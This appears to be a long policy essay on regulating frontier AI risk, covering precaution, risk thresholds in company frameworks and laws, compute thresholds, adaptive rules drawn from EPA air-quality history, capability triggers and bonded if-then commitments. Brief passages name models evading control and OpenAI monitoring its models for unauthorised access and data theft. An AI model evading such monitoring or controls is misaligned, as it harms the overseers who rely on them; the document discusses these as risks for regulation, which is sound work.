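None of these calculations distinguishes recoverable losses from irrecoverable ones. The precautionary principle does. In its weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This permits early action but still lets a government reject measures that cost too much. A group of scientists and activists issued a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest versions forbid an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe.

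HSE takes a position between the two. It requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations, and considers a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk.

The publication of a model's weights is a good test, since a developer cannot take them back. Suppose publication brings benefits worth 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 500 if it turns out to be dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) Under the strict precautionary principle, the developer must keep the weights until it can prove that they are safe, which may be never. The weak version allows a government to delay publication if the delay is worth its cost. A simple cost-benefit analysis favours publishing now, because the expected value is positive:

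0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

But a good cost-benefit analysis also includes the value of keeping an option open. Suppose a year of testing would reveal any danger, and the delay would reduce the benefits from 100 to 80. The developer then publishes only if the model is safe, and the expected value of waiting is

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72

Waiting is better here even though immediate publication has a positive expected value. If the year of testing reveals nothing and the developer publishes anyway, the expected value is only 22, so the delay was a mistake. The case for pausing before an irreversible step therefore depends on whether anyone will use the time to learn something.

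Opponents of precaution argue that forgone benefits are also a harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument against the strong precautionary principle, which he thinks would forbid every option, including regulation itself. If AI would speed up the discovery of a drug, some patients will die because a regulator delayed the AI, and their deaths are irreversible too. Nuclear regulators faced a similar argument. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. They proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant with the same output. A much lower limit might have led to more use of coal and more deaths.

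Delaying AI could cost lives, but a small reduction in the risk of human extinction could outweigh that loss. If a year's delay to all advanced AI cost 100,000 lives because medical advances arrived late, it would still be worthwhile, counting only the eight billion people now alive, as long as it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000. If it cost ten million lives, the threshold would be one in 800. People can consistently oppose the delay if they think the risk is tiny or that a delay would barely reduce it. Otherwise, it is hard to oppose the delay while accepting risk estimates of several per cent.

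People can also recover from a year's delay, because later generations still get the drug, whereas nobody gets it after extinction. This is a good reason to give irreversible losses extra weight. It is a weaker reason for permanent restrictions, because a ban that nobody reviews can also deprive later generations of the benefits.

### Thresholds in company policies and in law

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the nuclear safety goals. Behrens and Özcan compare it with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that their products meet the standard. They find that AI developers mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined danger levels that may or may not trigger a loosely defined response.

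Those levels are usually capability thresholds, which describe something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model reaches "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

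These levels roughly match HSE's zones. OpenAI treats a model below "High" in a risk category as broadly acceptable in that category and a model at "High" as tolerable with safeguards, while "Critical" calls for safeguards even during development. But a capability threshold doesn't specify the probability of harm. It resembles the core-damage benchmark at the bottom of the nuclear hierarchy, but there are no limits on deaths above it. Two companies could use the same threshold and impose very different risks on the public if one has ten times as many users or weaker safeguards.

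Developers can reasonably argue in their defence that they can test what a model does but can only guess the chance that somebody will use it to start an epidemic. The FAA takes a similar view of evacuation equipment. But the FAA decides what the manufacturer has to demonstrate, while an AI developer sets its own threshold and decides what counts as "meaningful" help.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable tiers of risk, explain which tiers are acceptable and why, and leave a safety margin. They must not proceed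 if they find the risk unacceptable. The developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable, so the Code mainly makes that choice explicit so that the EU's AI Office can question it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines the harm more precisely. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their thresholds. HSE also uses a figure of 50 people but attaches a maximum frequency to it, whereas California requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and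 lets each developer decide how much to accept.

New York's legislature came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 forbade releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law closer to California's. Companies had complained that "unreasonable" was too vague to follow, which was a fair objection without a number or an agreed test. A vague standard can still be useful because courts and regulators can develop it case by case, as American nuclear regulators did with "adequate protection".

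### Training compute as a first filter

Lawmakers also need to decide which models to regulate before anyone has tested them. Most have used training compute, the total number of calculations that a developer performs to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb gives the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

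6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, slightly above the EU's line. A developer can do this sum before training begins, and a small company can see at once that the rules don't apply to it.

A compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If better techniques halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both thresholds. The law would no longer cover the model, though it would be just as dangerous. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and obtain some of its abilities with much less compute.

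A compute threshold also misses some of the progress developers make after the main training run, as Xavier warned. Bengio and colleagues describe one technique that lets a model do more computing while it works out an answer. California's law counts later training by the developer towards its total, but not the computing a model does each time somebody uses it. A model that is harmless when it has a few seconds to answer could be dangerous when a wealthy user lets it work for a week.

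Lowering the compute threshold would catch more efficient models but also many harmless ones, because ordinary companies can afford more compute every year. It is better to use compute only to decide who has to run tests, and to use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU's rules partly allow this, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and can change the threshold.

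### Who should decide

Developers know their models best and can respond fastest, but they profit from a release while other people bear most of the risk. Behrens and Özcan want governments to set thresholds before a disaster forces them to. They note that the United States did not pass a safety law for federal dams until 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

A regulator has more independence, and it could separate scientific questions from political ones, as HSE did when setting limits on hazardous substances. A scientific working group first decided whether there was a level of exposure that posed minimal risk to workers. If it could not identify one, as with many carcinogens, a second committee weighed health against cost and recommended a level that good practice could achieve. Employers, employees and independent experts sat on both bodies, and the public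 could comment before the limit took effect. For AI, one panel could judge whether a model gives novices real help with a weapon, and another could judge how much risk the model's benefits justify.

But an unelected panel has limited authority to make the second judgement, and the industry may gain influence over the panel. Elected politicians sometimes have to take part. HSE based its limit of one in 5,000 on a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had debated the risks from these plants, and ministers had judged the risks just tolerable after improvements.

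*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) sharply criticises leaving such questions to specialists. It argues that the most influential approach in the academic study of existential risk combines three unusual beliefs: that people should aim for the greatest total well-being, that technology should transform human beings into something better, and that effects on the distant future matter most. The approach's best-known definition of existential catastrophe includes both human extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress, two outcomes that few people would regard as comparable.

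Cremer and Kemp also find the field methodologically weak, with ambiguous definitions, arbitrary categories of risk and little use of established risk assessment. They call it undemocratic because a few very wealthy donors fund much of it and few people share its moral outlook. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and those who put total well-being first must be fewer still. Cremer and Kemp worry that people who believe the whole future is at stake will justify dangerous emergency measures. They recommend separating the ethics of extinction from the study of how it might happen, bringing in a wider range of researchers, and giving the public a say in policy.

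One reply is that the case for controlling AI does not depend on those beliefs. A 1 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity means eight million expected deaths among people alive today. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct and that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. The figure for philosophers is also weak evidence about AI policy, since someone who believes in individual rights can object to a catastrophe as strongly as a consequentialist can. Another reply is that voters may neglect future generations, who have no vote. The study of AI risk also now has a broader base than the field Cremer and Kemp described. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues, although those experts are not a representative sample of citizens and the resulting assessment makes no policy recommendations.

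The criticism is more persuasive about how much risk to accept than about whether the risk exists. A vote cannot determine whether a model evades its operators' controls, but machine-learning researchers have no special standing to decide whether faster medical progress justifies a yearly risk of death of one in 5,000. Citizens could deliberate on that trade-off every few years, with access to the competing estimates, and leave decisions about individual releases to the regulator. Their answers may depend on how the organisers frame the question, a problem Cremer and Kemp acknowledge in existing surveys, so critics and supporters of AI should both help write it.

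A legislature could put a maximum tolerable risk into law, ask the regulator to translate it into tests, and require developers to prove that their systems pass. Politicians may be reluctant to vote for any number of expected deaths above zero. They can leave the number to an agency, as Congress did with nuclear power in 1954, but regulators did not set one until 1986.

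## Writing rules that change with the technology

A safety limit that is right when a legislature adopts it can be wrong two years later, because the tests behind it no longer detect the danger or safeguards have become much cheaper. Governments often find this out after an accident and then amend the rule in a hurry. They could instead decide in advance when to review the rule and how to gather the evidence they will need.

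### Learning and changing

Planned adaptation means committing in advance to re-examine a rule and working systematically to produce the knowledge needed to do so. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for examples among American federal agencies. Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton had all ordered agencies to review their old rules, so examples should have been easy to find.

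The team collected 32 initiatives, most of them in health, safety and the environment. It immediately excluded more than half, either because it could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they had changed nothing substantial. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

Some agencies changed rules without learning anything first. The Department of Transportation, for example, shelved about 70 regulations with no sign that it had studied their effects. Other agencies studied their rules but did not go on to change them. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of what its rules had achieved, but the staff the team interviewed did not know of any case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

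Only five initiatives combined learning with changing: air-quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and recommended nutrient levels for people and for animals. The number depends on how strictly one counts. Oye (2016) counts four from the same survey in *Lessons of the Past*, leaving out aviation and drugs and adding a review of radiation effects. The search was informal, so it can't show what share of all rules adapt, but it suggests that a president's order to review old rules has little lasting effect.

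In all five cases, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and near misses, and the FAA decides what to do about its recommendations. The board belonged to the Department of Transportation until 1975. Congress made it independent because cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice. It has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them. Congress or a parliament could set up a similar board for AI incidents and require the regulator to respond to its reports.

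How much an agency learns also depends on how thoroughly it looks for problems. In Oye's comparison of BSE testing, the United States tested 0.05 per cent of its cattle and found two cases, while Japan tested all of its cattle and found 20. American officials turned down extra tests recommended by their own laboratory scientists, partly because they thought the tests would undermine confidence in the existing procedure. An AI regulator that reviewed its rules using only the tests it already trusted could make the same mistake.

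### The air-quality standards

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress told it to complete a thorough review of these limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. EPA staff summarise the latest science, an independent committee checks the summary, and the head of the agency decides whether to change the limits.

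McCray and colleagues consider this the most fully developed case of planned adaptation, especially for fine particles. Congress paid for extra research on particles, and scientists designed a ten-year programme around the questions the next reviews would have to answer. The results changed what EPA regulated as well as how strictly. Early rules dealt with visible smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more closely to illness, EPA moved to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. An AI regulator might likewise start by regulating training compute and later find that another measure predicts danger better.

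EPA missed its deadlines from the start. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that the agency had finished one of the six reviews by the end of 1980 and finished two more four years late. The causes included slow internal and external checks, managers who waited for new studies, and turnover among senior officials. By 1994, almost 12 years had passed since EPA last reviewed the science on particles. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1994), a federal court held that EPA's delay had nullified the scheme Congress designed. The court ordered EPA to finish by 31 January 1997, 22 months earlier than the agency had proposed.

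EPA set its first limit for fine particles in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Legal Planet's *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards* (2013) describes the reviews that followed. EPA finished the next one in October 2006, four years late and after another lawsuit, and kept the limit at 15. It lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, after two more lawsuits and a deadline agreed in court. Based on EPA's estimates of the health benefits, the last 16 months of that delay led to between 600 and 1,300 deaths.

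McCray and colleagues suggest that a review cycle longer than five years might be adequate for air pollution, given the pace of the science. That would be too slow for frontier AI, because a capability that doubles every seven months grows almost 400-fold in five years. The air-quality reviews happened largely because outsiders could sue, so a review clause for AI would need to give somebody a similar right.

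The limit has since changed with the government. EPA kept it at 12 in 2020, under President Trump, and lowered it to 9 in 2024, under President Biden, after adding newer studies to its earlier summary of the science. In November 2025, under Trump again, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own rule. The court refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The judges called the five-year review an "action-forcing device" and held that EPA may also revise a limit between these reviews without repeating the full process, since otherwise it could not respond promptly to new science. A similar arrangement would suit AI, with officials required to review everything on a fixed date but allowed to act earlier on narrower evidence.

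After changing the limit, EPA also had to apply it. EPA had two years to decide which areas of the country met it, but Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reported in April that the agency had not done so.

### Later evidence

The search for adaptive rules since 2010 has been disappointing. Wiener and Ribeiro (2016), in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, describe several hundred reviews under President Obama, but very few of his administration's new rules required a later review. They add that such reviews are worthwhile because fewer than half of the official forecasts of a rule's effects that researchers have checked were accurate to within 25 per cent. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, still find slow progress, which they attribute partly to a mismatch between the goals of reviews and the institutions that carry them out.

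Other countries have similar trouble. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee complains in *From review to reform* (2026) that reviews too often find a regulation working less well than it should "and yet nothing changes". New Zealand now requires agencies to publish plans for reviewing their legislation and to report against them (Ministry for Regulation, *Plans for reviews of existing legislation*). That should make missed reviews easier to spot, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the findings.

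Speakers at a 2016 conference also gave a mixed picture, according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016). Robert Lempert of RAND observed that EPA's process for water-quality standards has the features of adaptive planning, but that the standards themselves are hard to change. Failing to adapt can do great harm. American regulators declared trans fats safe in the 1970s and did not require labels until the 2000s, although a large study had linked them to heart disease by 1993. Oye estimates that the delay caused between 7,000 and 30,000 extra deaths a year.

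This evidence consists mostly of case studies and counts of reviews. It shows that rules can be adapted and that neglecting them can cause harm, but not how much better adaptive rules work than fixed ones, because nobody knows how the same industry would have fared under the other kind of rule.

### Legal devices for changing a rule

Lawmakers can build change into a rule in several ways, and most laws use more than one.

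| Device | How the rule changes | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review clause | Officials must re-examine it by a set date | They miss the date, or report and change nothing |
| Expiry date | It lapses unless the legislature renews it | Deadlock ends a useful protection, or renewal becomes a formality |
| Delegated rule-making | An agency changes the details without a new law | A court finds that the agency exceeded its powers, or the next government reverses the change |
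| Technical standard | Experts update a document that the law relies on | The experts finish late, or companies dominate the drafting |
| Treaty adjustment | The parties vote to change existing controls for everyone | It cannot reach dangers that the treaty does not already cover |

An expiry date is stronger than a review clause because the rule lapses if nobody acts. Granger Morgan, a speaker at IRGC's conference, recommends expiry dates to keep rules from becoming outdated, and the United States has used them to force regular decisions on tax breaks. They are riskier for safety rules. The American programme for securing dangerous chemical plants against terrorists ended in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it in time, though nobody had shown that the plants no longer needed protection. For catastrophic AI risks, it would be safer to keep the rule in force and let something else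 expire, such as the regulator's permission to keep using an old test.

Delegated rule-making is much faster than new legislation if the law sets a clear aim. The Clean Air Act tells EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety" and lets the agency set the limits. American judges now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its powers, so a vague grant of authority over "advanced AI" might not survive a challenge. A broad duty can also adapt without a change to the law's wording. Participants in the 2016 conference contrasted Britain's general standard of careful cycling, which courts can interpret differently as technology and habits change, with much more detailed American traffic rules.

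Technical standards let engineers settle questions that legislators can't, but they can outlast their purpose. Morgan gives the example of cast metal parts, for which regulators required extra metal as a safety margin when engineers understood casting poorly. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains. He worries that regulators will impose a similar margin on 3D-printed parts and lose much of the benefit of printing them. Standards that specify a result tend to last longer than those that specify a design. UN vehicle regulations, for instance, mostly limit effects such as the forces on a passenger's head and neck, and leave the design of the car to the manufacturer.

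Treaties are the hardest rules to change, because an amendment normally binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by letting its parties adjust the timetable for any substance it already controls without a new ratification. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. Expert panels report at least every four years to give the parties evidence for their decisions.

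Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without ratifying each change. The treaty first required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They adopted one for hydrofluorocarbons in 2016. Under a similar AI treaty, countries could ratify a list of dangerous capabilities once and then adjust the test thresholds by vote, but adding a new kind of danger would still require ratification.

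### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act uses almost all of these devices, and its history shows how long they take.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
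| July 2026 | The Omnibus, a package of amendments, enters into force |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material begin |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems begin, postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 |

The original proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as choosing job applicants or controlling machinery. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many things. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, as chatbots became popular. The power to enforce them came more than five years after the proposal. If lawmakers had been unable to revise the 2021 text, it would have covered the wrong systems by 2026.

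The duties on general-purpose models were fairly adaptable once lawmakers had added them to the Act. The Act states them in general terms, and the Code of Practice supplies detail that its authors can revise without new legislation. The Commission can also change the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Every year, the Commission must consider whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need to change.

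The high-risk duties depended on technical standards that were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess what compliance required, so there was a reasonable case for postponement. But the Union had learned only that its standards bodies weren't ready, and nobody had shown that the AI systems had become less risky. By the criteria of McCray and colleagues, the delay looks closer to changing without learning. A better design would have included temporary requirements that applied automatically if the standards missed their deadline.

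As of October 2026, the Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for about two months, so it is too early to judge how well they work. The bans due in December have not yet taken effect.

### Planning a sequence of decisions

A legislature that doesn't know how fast AI will improve can also plan a sequence of measures and decide in advance what would trigger the move from one to the next. Flood planners call this an adaptive pathway. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan that England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the rest of the estuary from tidal floods.

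The planners did not know how far the sea would rise this century. They worked out how much rise each defence could cope with and arranged the defences in several possible orders, or pathways. Every pathway begins with maintaining and improving the existing walls and the Thames Barrier. The pathways later divide into options such as storing flood water or building a new barrier downstream. London does not have to choose among these yet, and planners are keeping suitable land free in the meantime.

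For each large project, the planners estimated when London would need it and subtracted the years required to approve and build it to get the latest date for a decision. Lead times are long. The present barrier first operated almost 30 years after the flood of 1953. The agency monitors indicators such as the sea level and the condition of the defences, and moves the decision dates if the indicators change. After its first ten-year review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

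The Dutch Delta Programme works in a similar way. According to IRGC, preparations for a long-term measure begin as soon as monitoring shows that conditions have reached a preset "signal standard", and officials review the safety standards every 12 years. Telling a real signal from noise is especially difficult. The Dutch setting is also unusually favourable because the public largely accepts floods as a technical matter, and AI regulators cannot count on the same acceptance.

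### Where to put the trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a specified action. It has to come early enough to leave time to complete the action. For example, if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year and a barrier takes 30 years to build, work has to start by the time the sea is 15 centimetres below the dangerous level.

AI capabilities have recently grown by multiplication, so the margin has to be much larger. Suppose a capability doubles every d months and an action takes L months to have an effect. If officials set the trigger at level T, the capability will have grown to

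T × 2^(L/d)

by the time the action works. To keep this at or below the level they fear, F, they need

T = F / 2^(L/d)

If an action takes 12 months to take effect and the capability doubles every 4 months, the capability will double three times in that period, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the feared level. If the capability doubles every 7 months, the trigger can be set at about 30 per cent of that level.

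| Doubling time | 3 months' lead | 12 months' lead | 24 months' lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 59% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 months | 74% | 30% | 9% |

Suppose officials fear a system that can complete software projects that would take a person 160 hours. If the length of project that systems can complete doubles every 4 months, officials who want a year's lead time would have to act when systems can complete 20-hour projects. If it doubles every 7 months, they would have to act at 49 hours. The programming tasks in Bengio and colleagues' report tripled in length in a year, which means they doubled about every seven and a half months.

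The interval between tests adds to the lead time. If assessors run the test only every three months, a system could pass the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. The lead time is then 15 months, and the trigger has to drop to about 7 per cent of the feared level if the doubling time is 4 months, or about 23 per cent if it is 7 months.

Officials also have to guess the doubling time, and for a catastrophic risk it is probably better to guess too short than too long. If they assume 7 months and the truth is 4, the capability reaches the feared level about seven months after the trigger, and is 2.4 times that level when the action takes effect. If they assume 4 months and the truth is 7, the restrictions arrive nine months before they are needed, which is a real drawback.

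The formula assumes steady growth, but developers release models in steps, so a single release could jump past both the trigger and the feared level. Progress could also stall just above the trigger, leaving a burdensome restriction in place needlessly. The formula also needs a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the length of a task, so it doesn't work for a test score that cannot exceed 100 per cent.

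Most importantly, capability is an imperfect measure of risk. A system with half the feared capability might be almost harmless because it cannot complete the last step of an attack, or almost as dangerous as a fully capable one because a skilled person can do that step. The trigger therefore works best for actions that are easy to reverse, such as requiring more tests or better security. Officials could attach stricter measures to a second, higher trigger that also depends on evidence of actual harm, if they can put those measures into effect quickly. To do so, they would complete most of the slow work after the lower trigger is reached.

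For public institutions that use AI, Xavier would also let patterns of incidents or signs of misuse trigger stricter controls automatically. This would help with abrupt changes, because officials would not have to wait for the next scheduled test. It could also produce false alarms, so officials would have to define in advance how many incidents count as a pattern and how serious they must be.

### Using AI to regulate faster

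Regulators could shorten the lead time by using AI themselves. AI systems can already summarise studies and compare drafts. They could also help with a problem GAO found at EPA, which knew about gaps in the science behind each of its standards but had not systematically matched them with planned and current research. An AI system could keep an up-to-date list of the gaps and the research that addresses them, and alert staff when a new study bears on a rule. It could also search a draft for loopholes. Morgan recommends that "red teams" look for ways companies might game a rule before it takes effect, while it is still easy to fix.

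The timetable that the court gave EPA in 1994 illustrates the likely gain from using AI. It ran for 40 months, from October 1993 to January 1997. Around 31 of these were for the agency's own drafting and decisions, and most of the rest were for outside scientific review and public comment. If AI had halved the agency's share, the whole process would have taken about 24 months. For a capability that doubles every 7 months, a regulator with a lead time of 40 months needs a trigger at 2 per cent of the feared level, while one with a lead time of 24 months can wait until 9 per cent.

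That is a useful improvement, but both figures are so low that the trigger might have been met years before anyone recognised the danger. AI can't shorten the remaining time much, because scientists and the public still need to read the proposal and object to it. Regulators would gain more by completing the procedure before the trigger is met. They could consult on a rule now, settle the legal challenges and leave the rule inactive until a test result brings it into force. The lead time would then only need to cover compliance.

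Faster drafting also creates problems. An AI summary can leave out an inconvenient study or misreport its result, so staff should check a sample of the summaries against the original documents. A court may ask the regulator to explain a judgement that no official made. Companies and campaigners can use the same tools to send in thousands of long comments, which would use up some of the time saved. The regulator might also depend on a model from one of the companies it regulates, so it should be able to switch to another supplier.

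AI can also speed up the removal of rules. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the US government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had built an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. An agency could use AI to find gaps in protection just as easily as to find burdensome rules, but it would have to instruct the AI to look for both.

### Who benefits when a rule changes

Adaptive rules meet opposition for several reasons. Companies dislike uncertainty, and Oye notes that they fear each revision will make the rules stricter. Established companies may also prefer the existing rules because they developed under them. McCray and colleagues also raise a question of fairness, since it is hard to justify making someone pay to comply with a rule the government may soon relax. A developer that spends heavily on a security system has good reason to object if the regulator asks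 for a different one a year later.

Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by publishing the dates of reviews, the evidence they will use and the range of changes they will consider. They can also make sure some companies gain from a stricter rule. Under the American acid rain programme, power companies could save unused permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which became more valuable when the government cut the total emissions allowed. When a higher standard becomes compulsory, an AI regulator could give faster approval to developers who already meet it.

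Capture is a harder problem, because every review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule, and the public rarely pays attention to the third revision of a technical rule. The air-quality committee shows how a government can influence the evidence as well as the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* reports that EPA announced faster reviews while disbanding a panel of specialists that had long advised its staff. President Biden's EPA later replaced the committee's members. Under President Trump, the agency reconstituted the committee again, with members largely from industry and state environmental offices, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The law requires EPA to explain any important departure from the committee's advice, but this is weak protection when the agency can choose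 the advisers.

An outside body could appoint the reviewers instead. The US National Academies do this for nutrition standards, and the agencies that pay for the work cannot choose the panel or approve its drafts. But independence also requires secure funding. The human nutrition reviews used to follow a routine cycle, but since their core funding ended in 1995, each one has depended on finding sponsors. A small levy on AI developers could pay for regular reviews, as long as the companies had no say in how the reviewers spent the money.

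The most serious objection to revising rules is that governments may do it only to loosen them. Wiener and Ribeiro found that official reviews have mainly looked at individual rules, often with the aim of cutting costs. Environmental groups seem to have the same worry. By April 2026, EPA was behind on its required reviews of ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide. Jenner & Block report that no one had sued to force these reviews, because the groups that would normally do so expected to dislike the results.

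EPA's reviews have been less one-sided over the longer term. McCray and colleagues found that they had tightened some standards and relaxed others, and the limit for fine particles has fallen from 15 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the court's 2026 ruling may make it easier for EPA to reopen a standard early with less analysis. EPA could use this freedom to tighten or weaken standards, but any revision must still meet the law's health requirement, and EPA must give reasons that a court can review.

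The court's refusal to strike down the 2024 limit on request suggests a sensible rule for AI: an existing protection stays in force until the government has replaced it through the full public procedure. Some protections should still be removed, because keeping a test that no longer predicts anything, as with the extra metal in cast parts, wastes money and staff that could go to better tests. The regulator can state in advance which results would lead it to relax a rule and which to tighten it, and demand equally strong evidence for both. A developer would then have a reason to pay for research that shows a safeguard is unnecessary, and the regulator would have a reason to check that research carefully.

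## Committing in advance to slow down or stop

A trigger defines when a company or regulator should act, but someone still has to act when they have more to lose by doing so. An AI developer that promised to stop training at a certain level of danger may reach that level when its product is almost ready and a rival is a few weeks behind.

### Why a sensible promise may not be kept

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best to announce but no longer best to follow when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once people live there, though, its best choice is to protect them. Builders can foresee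 this, so they ignore the announcement.

A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. A developer gives up very little by making it while the dangerous capability is years away, and may win some trust. When the capability arrives, keeping the promise could mean losing customers and staff to a competitor. Even if the developer was sincere at the start, its rivals can foresee this temptation, so they have little reason to rely on the promise or make a similar one.

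An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated capability or danger appears. It tries to solve the problem by settling the decision before the pressure arrives. A complete one has four parts:

- a trigger, such as a test result
- an action, such as stopping a training run
- a judge, who decides whether the trigger has been met and whether the action followed
- a penalty for failing to act

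A small example comes from OpenAI, which tightened its monitoring in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated systems monitor the company's models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who remain unsure are therefore expected to stop work that would more usually continue until somebody decided to stop it. The rule has a trigger, an action and a judge, but the judge works for OpenAI and there is no stated penalty. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

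Companies have reasons to avoid such precision on larger questions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that a fixed trigger reduces managers' discretion, while vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. A badly placed trigger also causes false alarms, which create pressure to relax the standard. But vagueness makes joint restraint harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who wanted to cooperate stopped investing in prevention when they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, because each expected the others not to invest.

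Mengesha tentatively proposes a public registry of if-then plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what they would do in a set of scenarios, and some would post money that they would lose if they failed to act.

### What a developer would have to lose

Suppose a developer deposits a bond with an independent body and loses it if it breaks its promise. If the developer cares only about money, it will keep the promise when

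p × B ≥ G

where p is the probability that the judge detects a breach and takes the bond, B is the size of the bond, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. If ignoring a pause would earn the developer $5 billion and p is 0.5, the bond has to be at least

$5 billion / 0.5 = $10 billion

With a bond of $8 billion, a breach would cost $4 billion on average and earn $5 billion.

Better inspection reduces the bond a developer needs to post. If inspectors raise p to 0.9, about $5.6 billion is enough, but if p falls to 0.1, the bond has to be $50 billion. The value of p also depends on whether the judge rules against the developer. If inspectors detect half of all breaches and the judge upholds four-fifths of those cases, p is 0.4 and the bond rises to $12.5 billion.

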